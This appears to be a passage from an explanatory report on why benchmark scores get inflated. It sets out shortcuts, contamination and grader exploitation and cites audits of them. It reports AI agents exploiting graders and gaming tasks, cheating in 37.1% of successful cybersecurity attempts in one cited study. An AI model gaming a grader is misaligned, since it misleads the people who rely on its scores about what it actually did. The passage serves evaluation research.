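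### Leaked answers and exploited grading

Two other problems inflate scores without the model having learned a shortcut from the data. Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a model may remember an answer without being able to work it out. Grader exploitation means that a model acting as an agent, with tools and several steps to complete a task, gets the credit without doing the task. Geirhos and colleagues count loopholes in a reward as shortcuts too, but they need a different remedy. If each problem were the only one, these tests would tell them apart:

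| Cause of the inflated score | New questions from the same source | New questions without the cue | Same questions with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Contamination | falls | falls | stays high |
| Grader exploitation | stays high | stays high | falls |

A score on a contaminated benchmark is not good evidence that a model generalises, because the test is no longer independent of the model. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K over time, since models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. They recommend keeping some questions private and checking whether the source material was already public. Contamination can also happen gradually, when many developers keep the methods that do best on one benchmark. Those methods become suited to that benchmark even if no model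 has seen the answers.

Contamination can end a benchmark's usefulness. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) lists contamination, errors in the reference answers and pattern matching among the problems with leaderboard scores, and argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit.

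When a model exploits the grader, the argument fails at conceptualisation, because the grade no longer reflects the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found signs of cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when they counted only the successes without such signs.

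The original success rate overstated what the models did honestly, but the lower figure, which leaves out the suspect successes, understated what they could do. The models hadn't been told not to cheat, and some could have solved the tasks honestly. When Kouremetis and colleagues told them to work legitimately, they solved about 36% of the tasks without signs of cheating (excluding one model whose run failed).
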